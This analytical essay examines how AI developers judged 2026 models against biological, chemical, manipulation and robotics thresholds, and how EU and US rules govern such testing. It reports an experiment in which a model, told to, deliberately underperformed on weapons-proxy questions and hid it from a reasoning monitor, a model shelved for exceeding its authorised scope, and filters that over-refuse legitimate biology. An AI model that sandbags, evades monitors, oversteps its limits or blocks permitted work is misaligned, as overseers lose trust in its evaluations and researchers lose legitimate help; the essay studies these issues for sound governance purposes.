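Acting without proof can make sense if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that needless safeguards cost *C*, that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs *L*, and that the model is dangerous with probability *q*. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

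$$q > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

If *L* is 99 times *C*, a developer should act once *q*, the probability of danger, exceeds 1 per cent. It can make that decision without knowing how much uplift the model gives. But "we cannot rule it out" doesn't give a value for *q*, and could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic had a closer decision to make in June 2026 about Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The evidence on CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, was mixed. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Like earlier models, it far outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. But in the DNA screening test it produced workable designs for only two of ten viruses, when even Anthropic's "low concern" mark required workable designs for all ten.

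Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 anyway. Given the expert exercises and the model's general ability, Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. The decision seems right, because one of the low scores was partly due to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded.

#### The evidence on CB-2

CB-2 was harder to judge. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches this threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

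The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could do this came from an exercise on crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than any of the three specialist teams. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

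Six teams are too few to establish much. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's view that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge. But every team used the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists used the model and a control group of three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but no individual scores. If every chemist with the model outscored every chemist without it, the result would be fairly convincing, because chance alone would produce it only once in 120 trials. If the chemists without the model scored higher in 3 of the 21 possible pairings of one chemist from each group, chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable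 to the model about 6 per cent of the time.

In another trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

Mythos 5 also did well on two automated tests that used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Its average result in designing RNA sequences beat at least three quarters of 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field, but not the best of them. It had the highest median score of any model tested at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and it still performed well when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data that worsened the other models' results.

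#### The verdict

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and because it showed poor judgement, for example by carrying out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic said this conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

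Some of Anthropic's other reasons are less convincing. One is that it couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, but that is not evidence that they would fail. Another is that getting the best results from the model takes scientific expertise and experience with language models. That would hold back a novice, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which could hire people with both.

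The verdict also depends on wording that Anthropic had recently changed. Version 3.2 required only significant help to such teams, and Anthropic's own finding about well-resourced attackers comes close to meeting that requirement. The requirement in version 3.3 is probably harder to meet. It may also be a better definition, because models easily met the old one on a literal reading. But when a developer revises a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily compare the new verdict with earlier ones.

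#### Safeguards and remaining risk

Anthropic added safeguards against novel weapons even though it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. When new filters in Fable 5 detect advanced biology, Anthropic's apps pass the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted biologists can apply for access to Mythos 5's capabilities.

These filters don't protect against theft. Anthropic kept its existing security and thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe states currently prioritize this. Still, states are among the well-resourced groups that could benefit most from a CB-2 model. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

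According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models three days later, after a US export-control directive.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has also judged several later models to meet CB-1 but not CB-2, including Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It reached the same judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It judged, again with uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

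In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR objects that the verdict on CB-2 relies on very few experts. It wants Anthropic to run larger human trials, work with third parties on new tests and commission independent risk assessments. The crop exercise supports this objection, because one more strong specialist team could have changed how the result looked.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. It had set an indicative score for each of eight tests. The table gives OpenAI's best reported result for Astra on each test. Where possible, this is a result that counts refusals as correct or comes from a version that doesn't refuse.

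| Level | Test | Indicative score | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 63.1% |
| High | ProtocolQA with written answers | 54% | 45.4% |
| High | Laboratory know-how | 80% | 90.0% |
| High | TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Virus-shell packaging | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| Critical | Effects of protein mutations | 0.60 | 0.40 |
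| Critical | Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed three of the four High tests, but OpenAI thinks two of these, laboratory know-how and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. On ProtocolQA, it scored below the 80th percentile of 19 experts, even with refusals counted as correct. The tests therefore leave doubt about whether Astra could guide a novice through laboratory work, and OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution.

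SecureBio also tested Astra before release. The model did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of biology questions and worse on another, although it set a record on the Virology Capabilities Test. It made clearer progress on a task that required rebuilding biological AI systems from published papers. Astra's rebuilt systems reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's High tests consist entirely of questions, so they could miss this kind of progress.

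OpenAI reasoned that Astra didn't need a Critical rating because it had passed none of the four tests. But the passing scores are preliminary, and OpenAI says three of them, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to set. The tests also cover only biological design, although OpenAI considers creative ideation another important bottleneck.

Low scores are reassuring only if the model was trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy questions and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Astra's failure on the Critical tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result would have been for GPT-5.6 Sol,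 though this experiment doesn't show that Astra held back on them.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests. Automated monitors can also interrupt a dangerous answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep asking for one. Vetted research organisations can get looser limits.

### Persuasion and robot control

King says the evaluations in Google DeepMind's manipulation study are the foundation for how the company tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Google found no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than earlier models, and it released the model. King doesn't mention any safeguard added because of the result. Google published the full study in March 2026, about four months after the release, so outsiders could not examine the method before the model came out.

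Persuasion plays a smaller part in the other two companies' 2026 release decisions. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, so it did not include it when assessing Astra under its framework. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on election integrity and influence campaigns, but did not use those tests to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold.

The companies therefore treat uncertainty differently depending on the capability. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model could give dangerous help with biology, it added safeguards. When Mythos 5.1's score on a flawed test fell in the range associated with harmful manipulation, Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. That was a fair reading of the test, but by Anthropic's reasoning on biology, an inconclusive result would itself be a reason for caution.

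No robotics result appears to have changed a release so far. Anthropic's policy mentions robotics as a field in which a model that automated research could threaten international security. This concerns models that speed up robotics research rather than models that control robots. In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in alignment tests, not because of persuasion, weapons uplift or robot control.

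### How far precaution can replace measurement

The best argument for acting on "cannot rule out" is that early safeguards make precise measurement less necessary. If a filter already stops most dangerous requests, it matters less whether the model would otherwise raise a novice's chance of success by a factor of 1.4 or 3. Anthropic says that, for this reason, it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the necessary safeguards in place. This is a good argument for the lower biological thresholds, particularly since laboratory trials take longer than developers usually have before a release.

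This approach works less well for the next threshold, where precaution is more disruptive. At OpenAI's Critical level, precaution would mean halting development. Suppose that needless precaution does 30 times as much harm there as at the lower level, while failing to act on a dangerous model does only three times as much. By the earlier formula, the developer should then act when the probability that the model is dangerous reaches about 9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Developers can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before they apply the higher rating, but they need a way to get it.

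gentic.news argues that this requirement biases verdicts towards "not crossed", because the evidence for crossing a threshold is so hard to obtain. It suggests intermediate warning levels, which would trigger some safeguards earlier. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5, but by choice. A written intermediate level would commit it to doing the same next time.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Within weeks it confirmed that Astra had, partly because experts could watch the model break into real, well-protected software in a laboratory. Biologists can't safely run the equivalent test, so a developer may remain unable for years to rule out that a model has reached CB-2 or Critical.

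#### Costs for legitimate researchers

Precaution also hinders legitimate work. OpenAI's monitors restrict help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, an ordinary part of many virologists' jobs. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that Fable 5's filters catch a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized wide coverage over precision to launch sooner.

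SecureBio's BioTIER results give some idea of the trade-off. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent. If these rates applied to 100,000 real requests, 100 of them from people planning an attack, Astra would block about 17 more dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 extra harmless requests for each extra dangerous one.

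That could still be worth it if a single success might kill thousands of people. Access programmes for vetted users also reduce the downside, although OpenAI's is for organisations, so a student or independent researcher may not qualify. Trials that showed which kinds of help make novices more successful would let developers narrow their filters, so measurement is still useful after safeguards are in place.

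## Legal duties and outside testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made these release decisions themselves, mostly using thresholds they had set. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require developers to assess or report some of the same risks. How much these laws add depends on whether someone outside the company can see the raw results, rerun a test and delay a release.

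### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

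Developers that sign the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That would include a chatbot campaign to swing an election, but probably not a fraud against a few pensioners.

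The Code requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It allows other kinds of criteria only for other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement unless OpenAI shows compliance another way. Google DeepMind has a manipulation level, but it is hardly measurable because it sets no minimum size for the effect.

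Robot control is not one of the four risks, but the Code lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of risk, so developers have to consider it when identifying a model's other dangers. A developer could conclude that it adds no systemic risk and never run a test like Drone-Bench.

#### Standards for the tests

The Code requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Testers must draw out at least as much of a model's capability as the relevant attackers could, and must try to stop it from deliberately doing badly on tests. Where appropriate, they also get the version with the fewest safeguards. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. These requirements are sensible responses to errors that make models look safer than they are.

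Developers have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" testing, particularly because the field has no stable scientific consensus, according to Ziosi and colleagues. For manipulation, the choice of test could determine the result. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study that ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a developer could test its model in one setting and learn almost nothing about the other five.

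The Code suggests that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks. Apollo had three days with Astra. Even 20 business days would be too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025. The Code mentions human uplift studies as one possible method but doesn't require them.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use the second exemption, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must know of no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

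Saturated benchmarks could weaken this exemption because they wouldn't show that the new model was more dangerous. The requirement to consider other evidence helps only if the developer has such evidence. For example, a developer that had run only two of SecureBio's question sets would have missed Astra's progress in rebuilding biological AI systems.

### What the Commission can see and do

Developers that follow the Code send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report contains all the evaluation results relevant to the risks, explains how the developer obtained them, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers can redact it only where national security law requires them to.

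Five samples are too few to check how often a model does something. If it uses a manipulative tactic in 5 per cent of conversations, the chance that at least one of five random conversations shows this is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

or 23 per cent. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and for manipulation tests it usually should.

The report also arrives late, since developers can deliver it on the day of release. If the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith, they can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report. The AI Office may get an earlier warning from each developer's safety framework, which has to estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. These estimates could be far off, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial were, but they would at least give the Commission a reason to ask questions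 before a model is finished.

For their most capable models, developers generally have to update the report every six months. They also have to update it when better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. This should make outdated results less of a problem. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because developers publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

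Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate models itself to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when it has too little information. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the separate power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office can't judge whether a developer is complying.

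The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company can't record the tests. This would be especially useful for weapons tests, because evaluators could reuse secret questions without worrying that the developer had seen them.

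Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can temporarily keep a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a frightening test result may not be enough. The Commission may also have little evidence of any kind before release, since the Model Report isn't due until then.

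Finding suitable experts could be difficult too. To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers of frontier models have probably worked for a developer in that time. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

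### The ban on manipulative systems

Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans some manipulative practices. It applies to finished AI systems, such as chatbots or sales agents, rather than to the capabilities of the underlying model. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers a system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

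The chatbot that gets a smoker to quit with an invented statistic would probably be legal under this ban, because it does no significant harm. A model could also be very good at manipulation without breaking the ban, if nobody had built it into a system that manipulates people. A developer therefore can't use compliance with Article 5 as evidence that its model is bad at manipulation.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but according to a European Commission report, the rules for enforcing it apply only from August 2026. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. With so little enforcement, the lack of announced actions is almost no evidence of how common harmful manipulation is.

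### US state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to update those plans every year. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own plan.

Illinois tries to fix this with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, outside evaluations, and release a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially changed frontier model. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and have an independent third party audit them every year.

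The audits start in January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For any company that must be audited, $3 million is less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

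Auditors will check compliance, not whether a model is dangerous. A developer that promises to run a saturated virology test passes that part of the audit by running it. If a developer promises safeguards for models that give "significant" help with weapons but never defines the word, the auditor has to judge compliance without a definition. If the framework leaves out persuasion, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject. Audits could still catch a developer that skipped a promised test or left an unfavourable result out of its report.

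#### Persuasion and robots in the state laws

Under California's law as passed in 2025, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

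The definition doesn't name persuasion, but it covers theft, including theft by deception, so a model that ran a huge fraud by itself might qualify. If each victim lost $10,000, the fraud would need more than 100,000 victims, and a court would have to accept the losses as a single incident. Changing millions of votes in an election wouldn't be enough on its own to meet the definition.

Robots aren't named either. A model that used drones to kill more than 50 people without human oversight would be covered. If an attacker supervised the flights, coverage would be much less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in California and New York, so coverage is probably similar in all three states.

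### Government institutes and voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, with the developers' agreement. Their access depends on what each developer is willing to share. It can still be valuable because, AISI argues, government testers can use national security information that others don't have. For example, they could test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons against classified information.

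In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models. That is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but it could miss a weaker open model trained for a harmful purpose, such as the small Llama model that researchers trained to persuade.

Under the EU Code, signatories must also give enough independent researchers free access to a model after its release, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. The access must cover the most capable public version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers could use this access to repeat a company's persuasion tests on new volunteers, or to find out how much a model's refusals had lowered its biology score.

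In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see tests that are left out of system cards and could raise concerns while a model is still in training. Whether outsiders benefit depends on the terms, because an evaluator who can't publish a disagreement or take it to a regulator can only raise it inside the company, much as a worried employee would.

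At the White House later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable. The table compares the access and powers that each arrangement gives outsiders.

| Arrangement | See raw results | Rerun or repeat tests | Delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers | Yes | Yes | In urgent cases, with initial evidence of a breach |
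| Independent researchers under the EU Code | From their own tests | Yes, after release | No |
| California and New York laws | No general right | No | No |
| Illinois audits | As needed to check compliance | Not required | No |
| UK and US government institutes | From their own tests | If the developer agrees | No legal power |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
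| White House accord | No enforceable right | No enforceable right | No enforceable right |

### How much to disclose about weapons tests

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of their weapons tests secret. The questions and answers could help an attacker, and a detailed account of where a model succeeded would show which parts of a plot it could help with. Publishing successful jailbreaks would show people how to get past the filters. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Giving outsiders a version of the model without safeguards is also risky because someone could steal or misuse it.

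The EU Code reflects much of this argument. Developers can remove details from public summaries if publishing them would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They can also require evaluators to have suitable security.

But these reasons don't justify withholding everything. An attacker learns very little from the number of participants in a trial, the control group's resources or the margin of error. For example, anonymous scores for the ten chemists in Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5 would show whether the two groups barely overlapped or one unusually good chemist had produced most of the difference, without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

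The commercial argument for secrecy is even weaker for weapons tests, because a company can publish the size of an uplift effect without revealing how it trains its models. Dangerous transcripts shouldn't be published, but vetted evaluators or a regulator can examine them in private. These reviewers should then be free to say publicly whether they agree with the developer's conclusion, even if they can't publish the evidence.
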